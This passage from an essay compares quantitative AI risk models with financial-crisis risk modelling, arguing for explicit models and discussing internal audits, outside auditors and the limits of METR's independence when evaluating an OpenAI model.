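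The financial case also suggests caution about tying rules to a risk estimate. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for AI developers and California's law SB 53 call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. Developers therefore have less to gain from a lower figure than banks had under the capital rules. That would change if regulators set a limit on expected harm and let developers calculate the harm themselves. A bank that lowered its VaR by 1 percent reduced its capital requirement by roughly 1 percent, but a developer just above the limit could get permission to release a product by lowering its estimate just as slightly. Jackson and colleagues add that a model covering only some scenarios gives a lower bound on total risk, which is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

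### The case for explicit models

These weaknesses don't make it better to rely on expert judgment with unstated assumptions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that people who must decide about a risk have no alternative to rough, contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a decision. An expert who calls an AI system "reasonably safe" has still made assumptions about attackers, defences and damage, which a model would let other people see.

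Murray and colleagues argue for publishing uncertain figures mainly because the figures help experts locate their disagreements. Two experts who disagree about the total risk can find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, and then look for evidence on that point. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that building a model is useful in itself. For example, it might show that attackers rarely succeed at a particular step without AI, and evaluators would then know what to test.

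Writing a model down also makes it easier to state the conditions its results depend on. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates warns that the essay's radical results hold only under "quite specific structural assumptions". Other researchers can change those assumptions and check whether the results still hold. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give very different damage estimates but rank three safety measures in the same order, which could be enough to decide where to spend money first.

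The financial crisis supports this argument, because in two cases a written model helped people find an error of judgment. Lehman's analysts had written down both their loss estimates and their view of house prices, so researchers could separate the sound estimates from the poor judgment. A rating agency's records included its model's results, so Griffin and Tang could show that the agency had enlarged AAA tranches.

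People may fail to correct a model even when they can, as happened with the published stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. More detail can also make a weak estimate look more accurate than it is. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about this in highly detailed models with little data, and some favoured simpler models that aim only for the right order of magnitude.

### Outside checks on developers' estimates

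In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues called for independent evaluation of risk models, institutions that can keep the models up to date, and "transparent and tiered disclosure". A detailed model of cyberattacks might be useful to attackers as well as reviewers. Giving different readers different levels of detail could ease this conflict between openness and preventing misuse, which also arose over bank stress tests.

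AI developers could start with internal checks. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes auditors who would assess a company's risk management and report to its board. It acknowledges that senior managers can capture such a team and that its value depends on whether staff can recognise bad practices. Before the 2008 crisis, UBS's internal auditors missed the danger in the bank's subprime securities.

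Outside auditors would have more distance from management, but they might still depend on it for work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats financial auditing as both a model and a warning. Auditors examine confidential information, and Congress tightened the rules on their independence after Enron's collapse. But they still depended on their clients, and inspectors repeatedly found audits that followed procedures without enough attention to detail. Rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest.

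METR described the limits of its independence when it published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and said their review had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".
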